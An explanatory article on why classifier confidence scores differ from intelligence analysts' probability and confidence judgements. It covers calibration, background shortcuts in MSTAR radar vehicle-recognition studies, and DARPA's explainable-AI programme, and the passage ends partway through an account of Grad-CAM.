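# Uncertainty, opacity and confidence in deep-learning classifiers used for intelligence analysis

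## Classifier scores and intelligence judgements

Intelligence agencies and armed forces collect more satellite images, drone video and radar returns than their analysts can examine, and they use deep neural networks to sort through the excess. A deep neural network is a program whose output depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules an engineer wrote. Many of these networks are classifiers, which assign an input, such as part of an image, to one of several classes, such as "tank" or "truck", and give the label a score between 0 and 1. Software often displays this score as the model's "confidence".

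The network gives no reason for its label that a person could check, and its score is often a poor guide to how likely the label is to be right. Over some sixty years, analysts have developed their own conventions for expressing uncertainty, in which "confidence" does not mean a score.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier might label the one vehicle in a small square of a satellite image as a tank, a truck or a missile launcher. The square is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of a pixel. The network's first layer multiplies small patches of the grid by sets of weights and adds up the results, producing a large output wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each subsequent layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it, and there may be dozens of layers. The later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as a row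 of wheels or a long thin shadow. Engineers call these patterns features.

The network learns its features during training, without anyone choosing them. Developers run it on thousands of images that people have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch so that the correct labels get higher scores. Any pattern that helps to separate the classes in those images can come to influence the scores, whether it is a turret or the kind of ground on which the tanks stood. Much of the opacity of these systems comes from this way of learning. An engineer can print out every weight and intermediate value and still be unable to explain a label, because thousands of values contribute to it at once and few of them correspond to anything that people have a word for.

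The last layer produces one number for each class. These raw outputs, or logits, can be of any size and can be negative. Suppose that for the vehicle in the square they are 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for launcher. A function called softmax turns them into scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, pᵢ is its score, and n is the number of classes. For the three logits above, exp(4) is about 54.6, exp(1) is about 2.7 and exp(0) is 1, which add up to about 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.94 for tank, 0.05 for truck and 0.02 for launcher (these sum to 1.01 because of rounding).

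The software takes the class with the highest score as the label. The detection goes onto a screen or a list, or leads to some action, only if that score is above a threshold. If the network scores a tank between 0.9 and 0.95, the analyst sees it with a threshold of 0.9, but with a threshold of 0.95 the analyst sees nothing and cannot know that the score came close. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that the choice of threshold is itself a source of error. Their example is cloud masking, the removal of cloudy pixels from satellite images, for which operators have long used thresholds that they found by trial.

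### Why 0.94 is not yet a probability of being right

Softmax makes the three scores look like probabilities, since none is negative and they add up to 1. It does this for any logits, including random ones, so these properties are no evidence that the scores are accurate.

A classifier's scores can change without any change in its accuracy. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 raises the score for "tank" from 0.94 to 0.997, and halving the original logits lowers it to 0.74. The label remains "tank" because multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor never changes which class ranks first. Three models could therefore make exactly the same mistakes but give them scores of 0.74, 0.94 and 0.997. The usual training method pushes scores towards the top of that range. It penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class, and once the network classifies nearly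 all its training images correctly, larger logits are an easy way to reduce the penalty further.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit does not change the scores. A score therefore compares the classes with one another and does not measure how well the image fits any of them. Even if the vehicle in the square is a combine harvester, the scores for tank, truck and launcher must still add up to 1.

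Analysts need a record of past results to interpret a score of 0.94 as a probability of being right. Calibration is the agreement between scores and results. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 940 of every 1,000 vehicles that it labels "tank" with a score near 0.94 are tanks. Weather forecasting is the standard example. An article in Issues in Science and Technology describes forecasters so well calibrated that it rains 70 percent of the times they give a 70 percent chance, and argues that decision-makers cannot interpret an expert's stated confidence without such a record. The same is true of a neural network's scores. Engineers have statistics for measuring the gap between scores and results, which can be wide, as the US Air Force found with an experimental missile recogniser.

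A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 70 percent of the vehicles in a region are trucks, a model that labels every vehicle "truck" with a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it will never identify a launcher.

### Errors in a list of detections

People who buy or use a classifier usually want to know how good its detections are, which requires precision and recall. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the model detects. If a set of images contains 100 launchers and the model flags 80 objects, of which 60 are launchers, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent. If a higher threshold reduces the flagged objects to 40, of which 38 are launchers, precision rises to 95 percent, but recall falls to 38 percent and the model misses 62 launchers.

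Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the model examines. A model might flag 90 percent of launchers and 1 percent of all other vehicles. On a military base with 100 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, it would produce 90 correct detections and 9 false ones. In a province with 10 launchers among 100,000 vehicles, it would produce 9 correct detections and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred detections would be correct. In Defense One's *What AI Can and Cannot Do for the Intelligence Community*, Zigfried Hampel-Arias and John Speed Meyers, data scientists at IQT Labs, advised caution with models for rare events and noted that intelligence work often involves such events.

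All of these figures come from tests, which measure performance on images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Hampel-Arias and Meyers give the example of a model trained only on images of commercial airliners, which cannot classify a MiG-29 fighter jet. If the classes are all types of airliner, a softmax classifier will label the fighter as one of them, possibly with a high score. Smaller shifts are more common, and Hampel-Arias and Meyers mention satellite images taken at an oblique angle as one that needs care.

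### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers divide the uncertainty in a model's output by whether more learning could remove it. *From Aleatoric to Epistemic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from randomness and noise in the data and remains however much data there is. For example, a tank and a truck of the same length may produce the same six blurred pixels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data can reduce it. A launcher under snow camouflage causes this kind of uncertainty if every launcher in the training images stood on sand.

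The boundary is less tidy in practice. Bilson and Cox work at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where measurement is the trade, and Bilson and colleagues trace a classifier's uncertainty to five places:

- errors in the training data, including wrong labels
- inputs that do not contain enough information to settle the class
- the choice of one type of model over another
- the fitting of the model's parameters
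- errors in the new input

Blurred pixels belong under the second or the last of these. More training images would not reduce the uncertainty they cause, but a sharper sensor would, so "irreducible" means irreducible with the current inputs.

An analyst would like to know which kind of uncertainty is present because the remedies differ. The sensible response to a blurred image is another pass by a better sensor, while an unfamiliar object should go to a human specialist. A single score does not distinguish the two cases. When the two leading classes have nearly equal logits, each scores near 0.5, whether the cause is blur or novelty. Novelty also may not lower the score at all, as the airliner model shows.

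### What an intelligence judgement has to state

Hampel-Arias and Meyers describe the output of such models as "intelligence foundations, not finished analysis". In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent illustrated the difference with a briefer who first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. Kent considered this about as close to indisputable fact as intelligence gets. The briefer then makes a judgement, that it is "almost certainly a military airfield", and discusses what the country that built it may do with it later. If a classifier rather than a photo interpreter had found the airfield, even the claim that it exists would have an error rate.

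Modern standards specify how analysts should word such judgements. In Britain, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets them for government analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains two separate frameworks. The first is the Probability Yardstick, a scale of seven terms for how likely a statement is to be true or an event is to occur. Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is. The Yardstick ties each term to a range of probabilities so that the reader understands "unlikely" as the writer meant it.

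Analysts also have self-interested reasons for avoiding numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a finding that Canadian analysts worried about false precision, but also about managers using the numbers to evaluate their performance. A classifier's developers can't avoid this kind of evaluation, because its scores can be checked against the correct answers whenever those are known.

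The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out a similar scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive offers two sets of terms and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them. The British and American scales compare as follows.

| British term | British range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
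| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | likely / probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

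Unlike the American ranges, the British ones have gaps between them. If a score of 0.94 could be read as a probability, it would count as "very likely" on the American scale but fall in the gap between "highly likely" and "almost certain" on the British one.

Under PHIA's second framework, analysts give a probability estimate an Analytical Confidence Rating of High, Moderate or Low, which reflects how sound and stable the estimate's foundations are. They base the rating on three categories of criteria. "Information base" covers the information and sources behind the assessment, "analytical rigour" covers how the analysts examined them, and "complexity and volatility" covers the subject itself, for example how fast a situation is changing. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where possible, what would reduce it.

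The Ministry of Defence's *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)*, the British doctrine of August 2023 on intelligence support to operations, requires analysts to use the Yardstick for probability judgements, and only for those. It does not require a confidence rating for every assessment. Each organisation may choose which products carry one, so a reader may receive a probability judgement without a confidence rating.

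Directive 203 makes the same division and also bars analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. Under the directive, confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. ODNI still lists it among its *Intelligence Community Directives*, under a notice that all the community's policies are under review.

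The rule about sentences grew out of complaints from senior readers that they could not make sense of the confidence statements in assessments, according to a 2019 paper that ODNI later released (National Intelligence University, 2024). In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, responded with guidance that told analysts to state probability and confidence separately, and the 2015 directive adopted this. Agencies still used different criteria, however, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". One analyst quoted in the paper thought the community was trying "to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

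Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, because an analyst with weak evidence should not be almost certain of a judgement. The university's paper gives an example with two invented countries. It treats "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence as plausible, but calls "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with low confidence nonsensical.

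### Two meanings of "confidence"

A classifier can produce that nonsensical pair without malfunctioning. Given an image of a MiG-29, the airliner model may return "Boeing 737" with a score of 0.99, although its training gave it no basis for labelling fighters. The display will show this as 99 percent confidence. As PHIA and Directive 203 use the terms, the score is at most an untested claim about likelihood, while confidence in the analyst's sense would be close to nil.

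An analyst who reads "confidence: 94%" beside the vehicle in the satellite image may write that there is high confidence that it is a tank, and a commander will take this to mean that the evidence is good. But the model computed the score from that one image. The score does not reflect whether a second source agrees, whether anyone has tested the model on similar terrain, or whether the enemy uses decoys, all of which a confidence rating is supposed to cover. PHIA (2025) also asks for full references, so that a solid evidence base supports each judgement, and a score alone gives an analyst little to cite.

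*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to express model outputs in the language of assessment. The standards already suggest roughly how to do this for the single tank. Suppose labels with scores near 0.94 were right 70 percent of the time in tests on desert images, and the new image shows snow. The analyst could then write: "The vehicle is likely to be a tank. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one image and on a model with no test record over snow."

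## Radar images of military vehicles and what networks learn from them

If a network has learned something about the desert, its test results there may be a poor guide to its performance over snow. Researchers have studied this problem for some twenty years with MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of radar images of military vehicles. Deep networks label about 99 percent of its test images correctly. A network given only the ground around the vehicles, in both training and testing, can still label almost three-quarters of them correctly.

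### How the images were made

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radio echoes. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes collected along the flight path into one image, with much finer detail than the antenna could give from a single position. Each pixel records how strongly a patch of the scene reflects the pulses back. Unlike a camera, the radar works at night and through cloud.

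Sandia National Laboratories collected the MSTAR images in the 1990s, and two US military research bodies, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, released them. The standard test has ten classes: two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, an artillery vehicle, an air defence vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle in the centre, on flat grassland. The vehicle casts a dark shadow behind it, where the radar pulses did not reach, and the surrounding ground produces a speckled return that radar engineers call clutter. Researchers train networks on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test them on images taken at 15 degrees.

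Flying a radar costs far more than taking photographs. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, which describes a later collection, gives this as the likely reason MSTAR stayed the standard for over 20 years. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still describes MSTAR as a key benchmark.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (ATR is automatic target recognition) that radar echoes from grass vary with its height, density and water content. In MSTAR, the ground differs between vehicle classes but is similar in training and test images of the same class. The grass therefore predicts the label in both sets, although it has no bearing on what type of vehicle is present.

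Li and colleagues measured one of these differences, the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), which compares the brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean of vehicle pixels / mean of clutter pixels)

At a ratio of 11 decibels, the average vehicle pixel is about 3.5 times as bright as the average ground pixel, and at 14 decibels it is about five times as bright. The ratio varies between classes, but for each class it is similar in training and testing. It depends on the vehicle as well as the grass, since a vehicle that reflects strongly will stand out on any ground. The texture of the clutter, meaning the pattern of its brighter and darker points, also differs between classes.

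### Hiding the vehicle

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR images, then tested it on copies with parts blacked out to find out which parts it depends on. They used existing maps that mark which pixels in each image belong to the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter. The table gives the share of test images the network labelled correctly, for all ten classes and for three of the vehicles.

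| Visible in the test image | All classes | BTR-70 (personnel carrier) | ZSU (air defence) | D7 (bulldozer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 29% | 4% | 0% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% | 98% | 72% | 15% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 5% | 99% | 87% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 6% | 99% | 88% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 2% | 4% | 80% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 70% | 4% | 0% |

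The network clearly relied on a shortcut for the BTR-70, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. It recognised 70 percent of BTR-70 images from the ground alone and 6 percent from the vehicle alone. It needed only the vehicle to recognise the ZSU, and the shadow was nearly enough for the D7. The overall accuracy of 98 percent does not show these differences.

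The training images had no such black areas, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar look of the test images rather than from the missing information. The network also labelled 97 percent of the ZIL truck images correctly from clutter alone, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may choose "ZIL" whenever a prediction is uncertain. They also note that some radar pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so pixels outside the vehicle's outline can carry real information about its shape.

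Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, deals with most of these objections by training a new network for each kind of masked image. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, on what remained. It labelled 73.3 percent of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. With a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels, the figure was 74.9 percent. Echoes from the vehicle are unlikely to explain the result, because accuracy hardly fell when the visible ground was further from the vehicle. Shaya also set the contrast of each image from its visible pixels only, so the brightness of the frame could not reveal how strongly the hidden vehicle had reflected the radar signal.

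With the reverse mask, which showed only the central square of 64 pixels, accuracy was 98.5 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for whole images. That square includes some ground, but an earlier study by Heiligers and Huizing, which Shaya cites, used masks that followed the vehicles' outlines and still reached 97.2 percent. The vehicle alone is therefore enough for nearly perfect classification, but a network trained on whole images can still depend on the grass.

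Shaya's experiment measures how much the ground reveals about the class, but a network could in principle leave that information unused. Two other experiments suggest that networks trained in the ordinary way do use it. Accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent when Belloni and colleagues hid the clutter, and it fell to between 50 and 60 percent in an experiment by Geng and colleagues, again cited by Shaya, that replaced the clutter in the test images with other clutter.

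### The background's share of a decision

Li and colleagues put a number on this dependence with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter, and the result is the logit for the correct class. Imagine covering all three regions with faint noise and then uncovering them one at a time. Each region raises or lowers the logit when it appears, by an amount that depends on what is already visible. A region's Shapley value is its average effect over all six possible orders. For clutter (C), with the vehicle (T) and the shadow (S) as the other players, the formula is:

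φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Here v is the logit when only the regions in brackets are visible, and ∅ means that none are. Suppose the logit is 0 with nothing visible, 2 with only the clutter, 4 with only the vehicle and 1 with only the shadow. It is 9 with the clutter and vehicle, 3 with the clutter and shadow, 5 with the vehicle and shadow, and 12 with all three. The Shapley values are then about 4.2 for the clutter, 6.2 for the vehicle and 1.7 for the shadow, so the clutter's share of the total is about 35 percent.

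This invented case is close to what Li and colleagues found. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. AM-CNN had the lowest share and labelled 97.2 percent of the test images correctly. ConvNeXtTiny had the highest share, and the vehicle contributed only 27 percent. Its test accuracy was also the highest, at 98.2 percent, so choosing among the eight by test accuracy would have meant choosing the network that depended most on clutter.

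Li and colleagues then randomly rescaled the brightness of the clutter so that the signal-to-clutter ratio no longer matched the class. The clutter's share fell, which confirms that the ratio is part of the explanation. But large networks still relied on the clutter, because rescaling leaves its texture intact.

By contrast, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a Fraunhofer conference paper, reports a network that classified MSTAR vehicles using only information on the target. Its evidence comes from saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that influenced an output. Heiligers and Huizing applied one of the same methods to another network and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. Both findings may be correct, since the networks that Li and colleagues tested also differed widely.

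### New ground and new angles

A newer public set, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, which its developers contrast with MSTAR's single grass field. The added variety did not remove the shortcut. In the standard test, Shaya's network labelled 90.8 percent of whole images correctly and 63.3 percent with the vehicle blacked out, where guessing would give 2.5 percent. Both figures may be too high, because that test divides the images at random and can put nearly identical views of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets. Shaya notes this problem when explaining why the study made no random divisions of its own.

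A harder version of the test trains networks on sandstone and bare soil and tests them on factory sites, city streets and woodland. The results show what happens to a shortcut when the scene changes:

| Input to the network | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

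On new ground, the network did better with the background removed, so what it had learned about the soil was misleading there. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, hoping it would learn better features. It was slightly better than ConvNeXt at labelling images with no vehicle in them, on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, and reached only 16.8 percent on whole images of the new scenes. Shaya suspects that the pretraining taught it to model terrain, but has not tested this. The study is a single-author preprint and covers only one network of this kind.

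Accuracy was still 30.8 percent with the background removed, so the grass does not account for all the errors. A vehicle's radar image also changes with the angle at which the radar points down. When Shaya held the number of training images constant and varied this angle, mean accuracy was 57 percent at a gap of 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. MSTAR's standard test has a gap of two degrees.

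Accuracy can fall further when a reference library lacks images from the test angle for only some classes. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy was 22.4 percent when the network had no images of any class from the test angle. When most classes had images from that angle, accuracy on the few that lacked them fell to 9.0 percent, because the network assigned most of their images to the classes it had seen there. An intelligence agency is likely to face this situation, since the vehicles it most wants to find may be the ones it has the fewest images of.

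Other collections provide similar evidence. Zhu, Geng and Yu (2022) found in *SAR database construction for ground targets at multiple angles* that well-known networks with near-perfect results on MSTAR did much worse on a data set called MiniSAR.

Engineers have tried several ways to make networks rely less on the background. Belloni and colleagues trained their main network with randomly shifted copies of the images, and a second network trained without them seemed to rely more on the background for some vehicles. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) describes a network that separates vehicle features from background features before it classifies, and reports an accuracy gain of 2 percent over other advanced methods on MSTAR and a set of ship images. A gain on MSTAR is weak evidence of success, though, because a network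 can score well there by using the background.

### Why the analyst cannot say what the network picked out

When a network labels a radar image "BTR-70", there may be no single feature that led to the label. Belloni and colleagues ranked the filters in each layer of their network by how strongly they responded to each image, and compared the 20 most active across vehicles. In deeper layers, the set of active filters became more specific to the type of vehicle and to the direction it faced, although nobody had trained the network to recognise direction. But the filters that respond to a BTR-70 do not translate into a description such as "eight wheels and a sloping front". *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) calls such features uninterpretable and proposes breaking them down into parts that correspond to how objects scatter radar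 waves.

Covering parts of the image does not always show what the network relies on either. When Belloni and colleagues moved a small black square across images of the ZIL truck, no position made much difference to accuracy, perhaps because several parts of the image could each support the label and hiding one left the others visible. For the tanks and some other vehicles, the most important area was usually the turret or another high part, a result that people can understand. An analyst who saw only those results might conclude that the network works much as a person would.

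Some predictive patterns are invisible to people. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this by altering ordinary photographs so slightly that a dog still looked like a dog, but a trained network labelled it "cat". They then trained a new network on many such pictures with the apparently wrong labels, and it could recognise cats in unaltered photographs. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that real cats share. The strip of ground in Shaya's masked images is comparable, because it looks like speckle and a person would hardly think of using it to tell a tank from a truck.

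An ordinary test does not expose such patterns, because developers usually draw the test images from the same collection as the training images. If the same grass appears in both sets, a network that relies on it will pass. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, whose 2020 work on shortcuts Shaya cites, write that networks in general tend to use the easiest cue available, which is often not the one their developers intended.

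An analyst can look at a photograph of a vehicle and disagree with the network's label. This is harder with radar images. Belloni and colleagues write that an untrained person cannot distinguish the targets in them, and a vehicle's appearance changes with the viewing angle. Untrained users, who most need the network's help, are therefore the least able to check its labels.

### The story of the tanks and the weather

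A popular story about neural networks describes the same kind of failure. In the story, the US Army trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified every test photograph correctly but failed in the field. Someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, so the network had learned to tell sunny scenes from cloudy ones.

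The tank story is probably a legend. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of artificial intelligence, printed a version in 1992, but nobody seems to know where it began, and those who tell it rarely name a laboratory or a published result. The details also vary. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, mentions in passing a tank classifier that relied on the time of day. MSTAR is a better example to cite because anyone can download the images and repeat the experiment.

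### Is complexity the problem?

The philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque if they cannot explain how the training data produced its parameters.

To find the causes, Søgaard starts with a model that people can follow, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then rules), and asks whether they could still follow it if it had one property of neural networks. He finds that a small model remains understandable with continuous values, nonlinear functions or internal variables that have no obvious meaning. A tree with a million rules does not, so he concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity. He admits that he cannot prove it is the only cause, but he has found no small model that is inference-opaque.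 Training-opacity arises because the order of the training batches affects the result and developers do not usually record it.

The networks that Li and colleagues tested on MSTAR have between about 300,000 and 28 million parameters, and nobody could discover that even the smallest relies on grass by reading through its parameters. Smaller networks are easier to inspect, but they can learn the same shortcut. The smallest had a clutter share of 36 percent, higher than that of a network almost nine times its size. Shaya also trained a small network from scratch, and it labelled 61.8 percent of images correctly with the central 96-pixel square blacked out, compared with 80.6 percent for whole images.

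Training-opacity matters less here than one might expect. No one can trace a particular weight back to specific images of grass, but Shaya repeated each experiment from three random starting points and got similar results each time, so the reliance on the background is not an accident of one training run. Researchers could also identify the problem from the data. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005, before the current generation of deep networks, that several recognition methods did well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared.

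Sullivan had already argued, in work that Søgaard cites, that complexity is not the main obstacle to understanding. What limits understanding, in her view, is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing in the world that it is about. She compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from pictures of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the model can add to their understanding.
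- One, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it reveals less about why people fall ill.
- One predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. It picks up grooming and photographic conventions, so it does not support the biological theory that its developers hoped to confirm.

Since the opacity is the same in all three, Sullivan concludes that the evidence must account for the difference.

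As with the moles, background knowledge supports a link between a vehicle's appearance in MSTAR images and its type. Physics explains why a vehicle's shape affects its radar echo, and analysts have long used such images to identify vehicles. But this knowledge reduces link uncertainty only if the network relies on the features that the knowledge is about, and the network may be using the grass, which has no such link to vehicle type. The masking experiments provided evidence about which features the network uses without anyone having to understand the weights, which supports Sullivan's view.

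They also show where opacity still matters. Researchers knew to cover the grass because they could see that an image contains a vehicle, a shadow and some ground, but they could not have designed a similar test for a pattern no one had thought of. Sullivan accepts part of this objection, saying that users need some high-level knowledge of how a model works and that indirect methods such as saliency maps can provide enough. But she is asking whether scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon. An analyst usually only needs to decide whether one label is right, and the results for a single class can be more useful for that than a general account of the network. An analyst who knew that Belloni and colleagues' network recognised only 6 percent of BTR-70s from the vehicle alone would have good reason to seek a second source before reporting one on unfamiliar ground.

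## Heat maps and other explanations given to analysts

An analyst who doubts a label cannot black out parts of the image and retrain the network, as Shaya did with MSTAR. The software can usually offer at most an explanation beside the label, such as a saliency map, which is a heat map showing which parts of the image influenced the output. DARPA ran a research programme on explanations from 2017 to 2021, and its intended users included intelligence analysts. Over roughly the same years, other researchers found that some popular heat maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights, and that explanations can make people trust wrong labels.

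### What analysts ask for

Jason Matheny joined IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, in 2009 and later became its director. According to Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, he often asked its analysts what they needed, and they always wanted more accurate predictions. When he asked whether they would use an AI model that forecast events such as weapons tests or disease outbreaks, they were enthusiastic, as long as they could explain the model to a decision-maker such as the Secretary of Defense. If the model warned that North Korea was about to bomb Alaska, they did not want to suspect an error without knowing how or why it had arisen.

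The analysts thus wanted accuracy for themselves and an explanation partly for someone else, who would have less time and know less about the model. Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, found similar concerns when they collected incidents in which someone gained or lost trust in an AI tool used in intelligence work. The most prominent factors were the tool's explainability and performance. These incidents show what leads people to trust a tool, which may differ from what makes it trustworthy.

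*Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Analysis*, by Baber, McCormick and Apperley, recommends that explanations include the relevant causes and features, suit their audience, allow the user to ask further questions and help the user decide what to do. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) also studied intelligence analysts in its 2022 report, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to UKAuthority's summary, *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, CETaS found that technical work on explainability concentrates on mathematics. It recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies, and wanted analysts to help test both the models and the screens that display their results. Anna Knack, the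 lead author, said it was also difficult to decide how much technical information about a model's performance to show an analyst.

### What DARPA built and tested

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes analysts who receive recommendations from algorithms that search large data sets. The analysts must decide which items to report as evidence and which to pursue further. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the patterns the algorithms learned can go out of date. DARPA hoped explanations would help analysts with both problems. The program was also meant for operators of autonomous vehicles, who need to predict what a machine will do before sending it on a mission.

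Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA had proposed three approaches:

- change a deep network so that it learns features people can understand, or produces an explanation along with its label
- use another type of model whose structure people can follow
- treat the network as a black box, vary its inputs and build a simpler model of how it responds

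Alan Fern, who led the team at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that all three involve simplification because nobody could interpret a complete trace of the network's calculations.

In one of DARPA's illustrations, an existing system returns "cat" with a probability of 0.93, while a planned one also lists the animal's fur, whiskers and claws. Several teams built something similar. SRI International's system showed the visual evidence behind its answers, and a team at Rutgers University chose the training examples that would best teach a user why the model had made its decision. Few of the early test problems resembled intelligence work. The Berkeley team's list contained xView, a set of satellite images, but other test problems involved cooking videos, StarCraft and questions about everyday photographs.

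The evaluation plan had people do a task under four conditions: with the explainable system, with the same system but no explanations, with partial explanations, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the explanations alone. Comparing the explainable system with the standard one shows whether making the model explainable reduced its accuracy. The evaluators planned to measure whether people liked the explanations, whether they could predict the system's behaviour, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system.

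By July 2021 the studies had involved about 12,700 participants, of whom about 1,900 worked under a researcher's guidance and the rest on their own, for example through an online marketplace. Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. The explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. The slides give no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large the benefits were. Users' preference for explanations is also weak evidence of accuracy, because people can like an explanation that misleads them.

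One of the studies shows why being able to predict a model's answers is not enough. Researchers at Rutgers and GE Healthcare gave radiologists example images to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. An analyst might similarly learn to predict when a classifier will label a vehicle "launcher" without getting better at recognising launchers.

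Explanations can also be useful even when no person reads them. Turek describes Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique that compares the evidence behind a new label with the evidence the network relied on in training, and can then change the label. It raised one network's accuracy on similar types of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, and on bird species from 82.3 to 85.0 percent.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, an account by participants in the programme, concludes that explanations must be closely tailored to their scenario. It also reports that many AI agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle. Given both findings, an explanation tool tested on video games may not help someone who studies satellite images.

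### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Raytheon BBN's system for DARPA used Grad-CAM, a common method for making saliency maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to complex patterns but the feature maps still preserve the patterns' rough location.

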